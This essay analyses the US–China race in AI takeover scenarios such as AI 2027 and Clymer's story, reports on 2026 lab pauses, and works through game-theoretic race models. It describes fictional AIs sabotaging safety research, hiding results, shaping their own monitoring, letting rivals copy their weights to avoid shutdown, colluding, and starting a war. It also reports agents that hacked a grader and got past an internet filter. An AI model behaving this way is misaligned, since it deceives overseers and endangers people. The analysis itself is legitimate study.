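# The US–China Race in AI Takeover Scenarios

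## What are AI takeover scenarios, and what part does the US–China race play in them?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans cannot take it back. A takeover scenario is a detailed story of how that could happen. Its writers invent companies, give months and percentages, and follow events from the present until people lose control. Scenarios combine forecasting and fiction, and the people who use them compare them to military war games, which can't predict how a war over Taiwan would go but raise questions that a general discussion would miss.

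The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. He and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an end, then scrapped it and started over. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people have read the result, including the US Vice President. The scenario has a "race" ending, in which AI kills everyone, and a "slowdown" ending, in which a small committee of executives and officials holds power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they aimed for predictive accuracy. They later added a note that 2027 was only the most likely year in their forecast and that their median dates were somewhat later.

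Both endings branch from the point where researchers find signs that their AI is working against them and are told that China is close behind. Many other scenarios include a similar exchange.

### The vocabulary

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary. In *AI 2027*, the fictional US company OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027, when it releases a model that outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and OpenBrain has it by December. The jump is made possible by an *intelligence explosion*, which is very fast progress that begins once AI systems do most AI research themselves. OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month in June, and every week by September.

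A *misaligned* AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenBrain's model Agent-4 aims to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats everything else as an annoying constraint. That includes honesty, because its training could rarely distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest.

*Compute* is the processing power, in practice specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI. In the story, American companies hold 70% of the world's compute in August 2027 and China holds 10%. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. *Distillation* is a less direct way to borrow from a stronger model, by training another model on its outputs. Outside the story, a committee member at a hearing of the U.S. Congress (2025) accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using distilled US models to advance its own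 platform.

The *race framing* is the claim that the US and China are competing to build AGI first and that the winner gains lasting dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes it as a zero-sum narrative common among US policymakers and think tanks. A press item from Senator Jim Banks's office, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), gives two examples. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, and two days later the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called the US a "superhero" and China a "supervillain".

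A developer's *lead* is the time the second-placed developer would need to match the leader's present capability. *Spending the lead* means using that time for safety work instead of further capability. When OpenBrain's safety team asks to shelve Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor, it is asking the company to spend its two-month lead. Opponents of spending the lead fear a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. US defence officials in the story wonder whether six months might be enough, if AI became so good at cyberwarfare that it left the opponent blind and defenceless.

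*Nationalization* is a state taking ownership or effective control of AI development. China's leader in *AI 2027* does this openly, by merging the country's best researchers into one collective under a company called DeepCent. The American version is *soft*, meaning it works through contracts, rules and personnel. For example, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. *Verification* is how each party to an agreement checks that the other is keeping it. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, presents five scenarios. In one of them, "Arms race", China proposes a pause in military AI, and the US refuses because it sees no reliable way to verify one.

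### The recurring plot

The details of the standard takeover story given here come from the AI Futures Project's race ending, which is the fullest version.

1. A US company leads. OpenBrain starts out three to nine months ahead of its competitors. DeepCent, short of chips, trails by about six months in mid-2026.
2. AI begins to automate AI research. At first the gain is modest, with algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would be without AI help. A year and a half later progress is ten times faster, and researchers who propose an idea often hear from the AIs that they tested it three weeks ago.
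3. China closes in, by theft, by a state-run effort or by both. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2. By September DeepCent is two months behind.
4. Signs of misalignment appear. Adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it *better* at some safety research, which is what one would expect if it had been using its wits to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also pick up thoughts of deception and takeover where the task gives no reason for them. All of this is circumstantial.
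5. Leaders judge a pause too dangerous. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.
6. The AI gains power, largely because people give it power. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. The successor becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials, then gets a role in the military, and then gets factories that turn out a million robots a month. After that it no longer needs anyone's permission.

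### What the race is for

The race explains why competent leaders would not switch the AI off at step 5. Without a rival, the story would need leaders who were ignorant or stupid, and readers could easily dismiss it. If OpenBrain stops alone, DeepCent reaches more advanced AI first, possibly with a model that is no safer, so an executive can take the warning seriously and still vote to continue.

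That reasoning only works if the evidence is ambiguous, the lead is short, and a deal with the other side looks out of reach. The ambiguity matters because hardly anyone would race to finish a machine that they *knew* would turn on them. *AI 2027* describes a world that meets all three conditions by October 2027, but the story can't show how likely they are in reality.

After the vote, in the AI Futures Project's summary, the AI keeps using the race with China as an excuse to get itself deployed more widely. It convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same case about the US in Beijing. A rival country can also give an AI somewhere to escape to. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Agent-4 expects to be shut down and deliberately lets Chinese hackers copy it. DeepCent's model,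 which is also misaligned, agrees to cooperate with it.

Even in *AI 2027*, fear of China is not the whole explanation. The summary mentions that the executives and defence officials who decide would lose a lot of power by slowing down. Partway through, the hope of winning also becomes a better explanation for continuing than the fear of losing. In November 2027, DeepCent has slipped to three months behind and China offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees with them.

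This also assumes that politicians see AI and China as linked. A reader commenting on the announcement of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, objected that the two are completely separate issues in a politician's mind unless he already believes in a race to superintelligence. Bessent's remark, only weeks earlier, suggests that they are not so separate in Washington. But "getting ahead" on AI is a much looser idea than reaching superintelligence first, so the objection still partly holds.

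### Where the device came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the mechanism a "race dynamic" in *Superintelligence* (2014). A project that fears being overtaken moves faster and puts less into safety. In his example, several teams compete, and each knows that working on precautions leaves less effort for winning. Without an agreement, they may all drift towards minimal precautions. The argument applies whichever countries the teams are in.

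*Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online group of early readers who went through the book chapter by chapter, asked whether the model basically captures what will happen without big efforts to coordinate. One contributor thought the only hope was collaboration so early and so intertwined that no party could cheat its way to domination.

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier, rougher AI scenario in August 2021. By his group's own account he got many things wrong, but he correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. *AI 2027* gives Bostrom's anonymous teams nationalities, shares of world compute and a gap between them that the reader can follow from month to month. It lists among its takeaways that an international race to superintelligence *will* lead to cutting corners on safety. The story illustrates this forecast but isn't evidence for it, since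 the same people wrote both the American and the Chinese decisions.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project varied the set-up. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, by a writer signing as Steven, three US companies are within a month of one another and DeepCent is more than six months behind. The US companies are racing mostly against each other. When the warning comes, the President orders Agent-4 shut down, reasoning that neither country wins the race if a misaligned AI does. *AI 2040* goes further, with the two governments ending the race through a verified deal. The group offers this as a recommendation, and *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it a wish list.

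### Nine scenarios side by side

The table covers only a selection of scenarios. It includes some that don't end in an AI takeover, because they show how the plot changes when the rivals do. Five rows come from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the web edition of the scenarios by Özcan and colleagues. The team built these scenarios by varying whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete, so it had to include some futures in which a race with China hardly matters.

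| Scenario | Author and date | Rivals | Warning | What becomes of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | AI Futures Project, April 2025 | OpenBrain (US), DeepCent (China) | Tests suggest Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research | Leaders find the evidence inconclusive and DeepCent too close |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | AI Futures Project, April 2025 | The same | The same | Leaders heed it: they bring in outside researchers and switch to AI whose reasoning people can monitor |
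| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Steven, for the AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Three US companies; DeepCent | An AI's software change kills four patients; later a memo on Agent-4 leaks | The President heeds it, but Agent-4 has already let China copy it |
| "Take-off", loss-of-control ending | Centre for Future Generations, July 2025 | FrontierAI (US), UnboundAI (China) | A small team suspects the models only act aligned | Executives see systems that work, and no one will give a rival six months |
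| "Arms race" | Centre for Future Generations, July 2025 | US and Chinese state-backed projects | Neither state has a plan for an intelligence explosion; China proposes a pause | The US refuses a deal it cannot verify |
| "Diplomacy" | Centre for Future Generations, July 2025 | US and China, under a pause agreement | Safety experts want trusted outside scientists to have access to the models | Both states fear exposing military uses, and later loosen the pause to gain an edge |
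| "Big AI" | Centre for Future Generations, July 2025 | A few dominant companies; China lags | Deepfake crises | The US moves to restrict open models, and the big firms consolidate control |
| "Plateau", decentralised-mayhem ending | Centre for Future Generations, July 2025 | Companies; talk of an arms race has faded | A developer warns that outsiders have stripped the safeguards from its openly released model | Few take it seriously |
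| *AI 2040* | AI Futures Project, July 2026 | US and China | Superintelligence is on course for 2030 | Both governments heed it and delay superintelligence to 2040 |

"Plateau" is the most instructive of the cases without a foreign rival. AI progress stalls, defence analysts conclude that the technology won't deliver a decisive military edge, and the race story becomes less persuasive even though the US–China trade war continues. The story had depended on belief in that military edge as well as on hostility between the two countries.

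"Plateau" ends with widespread automated cybercrime, and the darker version of "Big AI" ends with a handful of firms that governments can't challenge. Neither story ends with AI systems in power. In this selection, every story where an AI takes over or comes close has China as a rival.

That pattern is weak evidence, because the nine stories come from two organisations that were in touch. The Centre for Future Generations says it had informal exchanges with the *AI 2027* project while building its own scenarios, and some of the plot points match closely. In both *AI 2027* and "Arms race", Chinese planners consider waiting for a better American model before trying to steal one, because they expect to get only one chance. In both, China gathers its AI researchers in a special zone beside a giant power station, nuclear in one story and hydroelectric in the other.

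## How does the race make leaders ignore a warning, and has that happened?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's tests in September 2027 turn up signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. In October, a committee votes on whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings based on the decision. The text gives the evidence, the arguments and the vote count, so a reader can see fairly precisely how the race with China affects the decision.

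### From the first evidence to the vote

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain uses its previous model, Agent-3, to test Agent-4. Adding random noise improves Agent-4's safety research but not its work on most other tasks, which fits sabotage better than chance. Probes also raise red flags. OpenBrain's safety team has built deliberately misaligned models for practice, and found that its training wouldn't fix them and its tests wouldn't detect them. Agent-4's good behaviour so far is therefore little reassurance, though the practice models aren't evidence about its goals.

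The doubters at OpenBrain reply that probes and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, both give false alarms. They also say that even a misaligned Agent-4 couldn't do much harm while Agent-3 watches it inside a secure datacentre. The first point is fair, but the second is much weaker, because the race led OpenBrain to put Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity before there was any warning. Agent-4 got that job because it is a superhuman hacker and OpenBrain fears Chinese infiltration.

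Only about ten people in OpenBrain's secure project have a year or more of experience in aligning very advanced AI. The safety researchers circulate their warning in a memo, and the company's leaders take an interest. But DeepCent is two months behind, and if OpenBrain pauses alone, it could hand China the lead "and with it, control over the future". In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. China's support for a pause is awkward for the people who want to continue, because they are about to argue that a treaty is too unlikely to wait for.

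The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee that includes OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees. Officials want the committee because they worry about misalignment, but also about job losses and one company holding so much power.

The concerned researchers tell the committee that years of progress are now happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of AI takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They see only two ways to slow down without giving up the lead, and consider both extreme. The government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The CEO pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training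 and better monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

Nobody in the scene asks what the two-month gap means. In August, AIs were making research 10 times faster at DeepCent and 25 times faster at OpenBrain, and new chip restrictions made the gap more likely to grow than to shrink. A committee member could have argued from this that OpenBrain had some time to spare, though working out how much would take a separate calculation.

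In one branch the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 inside the company, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The evidence and DeepCent's position are the same in both, so the outcome depends on how two members vote. The AI Futures Project attributes the change to "immense public pressure" and the committee's own fears of misalignment. In this story, race pressure can sway a divided committee, but enough public anger can outweigh it. The matching vote counts are a narrative device, not an estimate that the two outcomes are equally likely.

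After the vote to continue, OpenBrain edits its Spec, the written goals and rules its models are supposed to follow, and retrains Agent-4 slightly with a new technique. This removes the warning signs without fixing the problem, which is arguably worse than doing nothing because the company loses the evidence it had.

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain at first leaves Agent-4 running. It locks the memory that the copies share, so that they have to write to one another in English, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers separately question frozen versions of the model from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on. The versions can't coordinate their stories, so they contradict one another. The researchers work out that Agent-4 has mostly solved how to read an AI's internal workings, and that it was hiding the solution so that it could align the next model to itself.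 This convinces the leadership to shut Agent-4 down.

By November, a few weeks of questioning have turned inconclusive evidence into conclusive evidence. Without DeepCent, OpenBrain would have lost almost nothing by taking those weeks, and inconclusive evidence would have been an obvious reason to look for more. With DeepCent two months behind, it becomes a reason to carry on. The race in this scene discourages OpenBrain from checking the warning, because checking uses up some of its lead, but it doesn't hide the warning from anyone.

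The cautious branch also slows OpenBrain's research without ending the race. The replacement model, Safer-1, speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. DeepCent closes in, and to protect the lead the President has to make OpenBrain's American competitors sell it most of their compute.

### When the AI does the persuading

Until the vote, people bring up China without prompting from the AI, and they are right that DeepCent is two months behind. In the race branch, the AI then starts bringing up China for its own purposes.

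In November 2027 Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, wants more autonomy. It knows what evidence would make the committee call a halt, and it makes sure none appears. The AI Futures Project says the committee isn't particularly hard to persuade, because it has already decided that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind. Agent-5 offers to improve power plants, develop profitable products and lobby the government for OpenBrain. With the military's cooperation, it could also carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China and win the arms race outright. The jubilant committee grants Agent-5 more autonomy in all these areas. It keeps the existing monitoring system as a safeguard, although Agent-5 designed much of that system and is trying to sabotage it.

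By mid-2028, Agent-5 has shifted from promoting opportunities to warning of threats. It promises the US military an answer to China's supposed new weapons within a few months, and commanders who disliked taking humans out of the loop set aside their discomfort. DeepCent's AI is giving Beijing the same advice. The two AIs have already agreed to support each other's interests against the humans, so each military is arming itself on the advice of an AI that is cooperating with its enemy's AI.

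Better information about DeepCent might have helped the committee in October 2027. It seems much less likely to help the generals in 2028, when Agent-5 advises most senior officials and outperforms every human analyst they could ask for a second opinion. If an AI in that position supplies the evidence, it can make the race look close even when it isn't.

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) is a weaker example than it first appears of an AI using the Chinese threat to get itself deployed. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls the story his worst nightmare, not a prediction. Its leading company, OpenEye, has two American rivals four months behind it and a Chinese rival seven months behind. There is "little time to catch one's breath", and the plan is to continue without slowing down. Because the American rivals are closer, the pressure on OpenEye is at least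 as much commercial as national.

In Clymer's scenario, a competitor's AI correctly accuses OpenEye's model, U3, of being misaligned. Government officials dismiss the accusation because companies that lag behind have every incentive to call the leader reckless, and because "America MUST WIN". *AI 2027* barely touches on this way for a race to defeat warnings, which seems to merit more attention than it gets. In a race, the people best placed to recognise a dangerous model at another company also gain the most if that company has to stop, so it isn't stupid for an official to discount what they say.

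U3 also relies on the race. It estimates that people would need nearly six months to remove its malware from OpenEye's machines, and that the company is unlikely to accept such a delay with competitors so close.

U3 has no time to wait for heads of state to deploy it in their militaries, so it forges intelligence to start a war between the US and China. The CIA becomes confident that China will invade Taiwan in three months, while Chinese leaders learn of an American plan to strike their AI supply chains. U3 then imitates a commander's voice and orders a US naval ship to fire. The war uses up most of both countries' long-range conventional missiles, and U3 releases its bioweapons on a world that is less able to hit back. All this happens even though an agreement between the two governments limits the deployment of superhuman AI. The AI in *AI 2027* exploits the rivalry to get both countries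 to arm it, whereas the AI in Clymer's story exploits it to make them use up their weapons on each other. The two stories aren't independent, since Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who both co-wrote *AI 2027*, for conversations that inspired his.

### What companies did with the warnings of 2026

Real companies also had warnings in 2026, and their employees were the first to respond. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including CEOs and chief scientists, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The count soon passed 1,200. The statement, as quoted by Fortune (2026), says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

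The request is modest. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and gives the signatories' argument as being that no single company or country can slow things down alone. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses the request and reads it as a call to prepare for coordination later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among AI developers that progress may soon demand a slowdown and that no lab can afford to brake by itself. (In a prisoner's dilemma each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated.)

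OpenBrain's researchers ask their company to stop using a model. The real signatories assume that one company can't stop alone and ask for the means to stop together, so in a sense they have already accepted the argument that defeats the OpenBrain memo. Their request is good evidence that people inside the industry feel the pressure the scenarios describe, but weaker evidence that the pressure is as strong as they think, because three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training without waiting for anyone.

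In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for deployment, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, until 28 August. Six days later, it began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

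Anthropic, which had experienced similar but less severe incidents, stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It announced this at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to a series of incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that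 it had additional safeguards in place. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

These cases show that companies in a race sometimes stop for a warning. OpenAI paused more than once, even though it had a strong competitor in Anthropic throughout. The September pause resembles what OpenBrain's safety team asks for, because a model that can't use tools is of little use as a researcher.

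These cases may not tell us much about the vote on Agent-4, because in most of them the warning was an event. Nobody had to interpret a probe to know that agents had broken into Hugging Face, and no one at OpenAI could argue that it was a false alarm. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the story because it rested on internal tests, but a company can withhold a release without slowing down. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain also withholds Agent-2 on safety grounds but keeps using it for research, which is mainly what it wanted to do anyway.

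The pauses whose length is known were also short. A two-week pause does little harm to a company even when a rival is close behind, and OpenBrain could have paused for that long too. The rival was also American. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, judges in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the West's position. If he is right, nobody at OpenAI had to choose between a pause and a Chinese victory. None of the 2026 cases combines disputed evidence, a halt that could last for months and a Chinese developer two months behind, as the story does.

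The best evidence on that harder case is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that it ties to more capable models. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the new version drops the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That competitor needn't be Chinese. This is the argument that OpenBrain's executives make, and Anthropic, which has a better claim than most companies to take safety seriously, wrote it down in advance. The pause in August doesn't contradict the policy, because Anthropic stopped only certain kinds of training for a few weeks and kept developing its models. It does suggest that the newsletter Transformer's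 headline about the change, "The end of voluntary pauses", was a little premature.

### China in the argument over slowing down

By September the heads of the companies were publicly asking to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons in his essay. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable but equally misaligned version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that if a slowdown gave researchers even one or two more years before models reached critical levels of capability, they could use that time to greatly reduce the risk.

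Amodei also explains that he saw little sense in earlier calls for a pause for a reason unrelated to China. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone in a significant way, so a pause would have given researchers nothing useful to study. Leaders can also ignore a warning because they think it is premature, but the scenarios focus on the rival and say little about this.

China does shape what he proposes. In the first of his three steps, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Amodei wants to do this "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead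 in AI". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the US and its allies. He therefore supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. He wants to hold China back so that the US has a larger lead and can give up more of it to work on safety.

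Alberto reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the plan. The sharpest criticism of the China passage comes from Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*. He accepts that the US can't just stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would have to be and how long it would have to last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter so much. He also asks why anyone should assume that the US would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors. OpenBrain's committee overlooks this question when it compares an American lead with a Chinese one, although the memo its members are considering is about a third possibility, that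 the US leads but doesn't control its AI.

President Trump rejected the slowdown in a series of posts on Truth Social, declaring that "Whoever wins AI wins" (Leavy, 2026, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*). Leavy agrees with Trump and, as his title indicates, thinks a slowdown would benefit China. At the end of September, CBS News and the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI and had said that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes".

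This is close to the reverse of *AI 2027*, where company leaders want to press on and the White House is nervous. It also makes the race framing look more important than the companies' behaviour alone would suggest, since Amodei writes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. But refusing to slow down in general is different from overriding a warning about a particular model, and the administration's record is more mixed than the president's posts suggest. Earlier in 2026, Fortune reports, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. The government was therefore willing to delay the country's leading developers during the race. But export controls exist largely to keep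 technology out of rivals' hands, so delays on those grounds hardly show the government putting caution ahead of competition.

The Chinese reaction was hostile as well. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, which called the essay an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This was predictable, since the plan for slowing down includes chip restrictions on China alone. Such a slowdown may do little to calm a race, because Amodei argues that America's lead gives it room to be cautious, while readers in Beijing can see the plan as a proposal to make that lead permanent.

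In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, measures to pace the frontier, and speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and he welcomes the White House's agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But he still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and the first reason he gives is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. OpenBrain's leaders could have made the same promise in good faith and still voted to continue, because nothing in the memo on Agent-4 forced them to change their minds.

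## How big a lead does a developer need before it can afford to pause?

Suppose a developer is *L* months ahead and finds a fault in its model that would take *T* months of safety work to fix. If the developer stops all other work and its rival doesn't, the rival catches up after *L* months. The developer will therefore still lead after the repair only if *T* is smaller than *L*. If *T* is larger, the rival draws level before the repair is finished and can go on to build a stronger model, possibly with the same fault.

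A leader acting alone can delay by no more than its lead without falling behind, whether it stops or slows down. For example, a developer that is eight months ahead and drops to half speed stays ahead for sixteen months. It makes eight months of progress in that time, so it has delayed its next steps by eight months, the same as if it had stopped.

OpenBrain's committee in *AI 2027* knows that *L* is about two months but never asks for an estimate of *T*. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down in October 2027 and OpenBrain has a model that it can both understand and trust in January 2028, so *T* is about three months. DeepCent catches up by December, which leaves OpenBrain a month short. OpenBrain gets through that month because the President has forced its American competitors to sell it their compute.

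### What a month is worth

A lead of a given number of months is worth more once AI speeds up research, because each month brings more progress. The AI Futures Project applies its speed-up multipliers only to algorithms, which it credits with about half of normal progress. The other half comes from adding compute, which continues at its usual pace, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithms makes overall progress only about five times faster. At that pace, a two-month lead equals about ten months of ordinary progress. With OpenBrain's 25-fold speed-up in August 2027, the same lead equals about 26 months.

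"Two months behind" is also ambiguous when the two sides move at different speeds. It could mean that OpenBrain was at DeepCent's level two months ago, or that DeepCent needs two more months to reach OpenBrain's current level. Only the second measures how long OpenBrain could pause before DeepCent caught up. OpenBrain's speed-up rose from 10-fold in June to 25-fold in August. If OpenBrain was at DeepCent's level two months ago and has averaged a 17.5-fold speed-up since, DeepCent has 35 months of ordinary algorithmic progress to make up, which would take three and a half months at its own tenfold pace. The true figure would be lower, because DeepCent's AIs improve as it catches up. Still, a committee that needed a three-month pause and thought it had only two months might have had enough time.

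AI can speed up safety work too, which shortens *T*. But a developer that distrusts its best model can't safely use that model to investigate itself, so it has to rely on older, slower models while its rival continues at full speed.

### A model of the race

Measuring a lead in months leaves out how badly each side wants to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes this in a simple model. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success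 as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capability and the laggard is a distance *D* behind, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*, where *s* is the leader's level.

- If the laggard goes just below that level, it wins, and its AI works with a probability of about *s* − *D*. Its own success counts as 1, so this gamble is worth about *s* − *D*.
- If the laggard accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the laggard values that at 1 − *e*. Defeat is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*).

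The laggard prefers to lose if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking the laggard, so it chooses *D*/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but don't show these steps.

With *D* = 0.1, the leader is ahead by as much as a team would gain from giving up a tenth of full safety. The results depend heavily on enmity:

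| Enmity *e* | Leader's safety level *D*/*e* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% |

In the model, therefore, a lead is big enough for complete safety when *D* is at least as large as *e*. A small lead is enough if the developer's rival hardly minds losing, but the developer needs a very large one if its rival would hate to lose.

In the middle row, both developers would be better off if the leader surrendered. In equilibrium the leader's AI works 20% of the time, so the race is worth 0.2 to the leader and 0.1 to the laggard. If the leader instead insisted on complete safety and let the laggard win at a safety level of 0.9, the outcome would be worth 0.45 to the leader and 0.9 to the laggard. But once the laggard has settled on 0.9, the leader can win at a safety level just below 1, so it has a strong incentive to abandon its promise of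 complete safety. The laggard then cuts its own safety, and each keeps responding to the other's cuts with more of its own.

The paper's most surprising finding is that more information about capabilities can raise the chance of disaster. Suppose that two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and that enmity is 1. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and 67% if both know everything. With enmity at 0.5, the figures are 0% and 42%. A team that can't tell whether the race is close has less reason to take risks, while a leader that can see a rival just behind it has to cut safety to stay ahead. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is lower than with full knowledge when enmity is at its maximum, but it can be higher when enmity is low and cutting safety matters more than capability.

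The model is a single move. Nobody can wait, learn and decide again later, which is what a pause is for.

### What later models change

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states deciding when to deploy a risky technology. In each period, a state can deploy the technology, choose a weaker but safer version, or wait until it understands the technology better. Knowledge grows randomly, so the laggard may catch up, and a disaster hurts both states.

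In the 2013 model with public information, a larger lead never increases the risk, but in Stafford and colleagues' model it can. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard holds back and a gap is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand, and the risk *falls* if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are neck and neck have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind can win only by cutting a corner. So as a country widens its lead, its rival could pass through the most dangerous position before falling out of contention.

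Safety research can backfire in this model as well. In one example with enmity at 0.3, the laggard stays out of the race if its best technology has a disaster risk slightly above 17%. If safety research lowers that risk below 17%, both states deploy the most powerful version they have, which raises the overall danger. Larger improvements still make the race safer. Raising enmity, by contrast, never reduces the risk.

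Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, partly reverse the earlier result about information. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut back on safety to win. On balance, public information turns out to be less risky than private information, except when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. The race to superintelligence, as its believers describe it, fits that exception. If those believers are wrong about how decisive a small lead is, both governments would be safer knowing the size of the gap.

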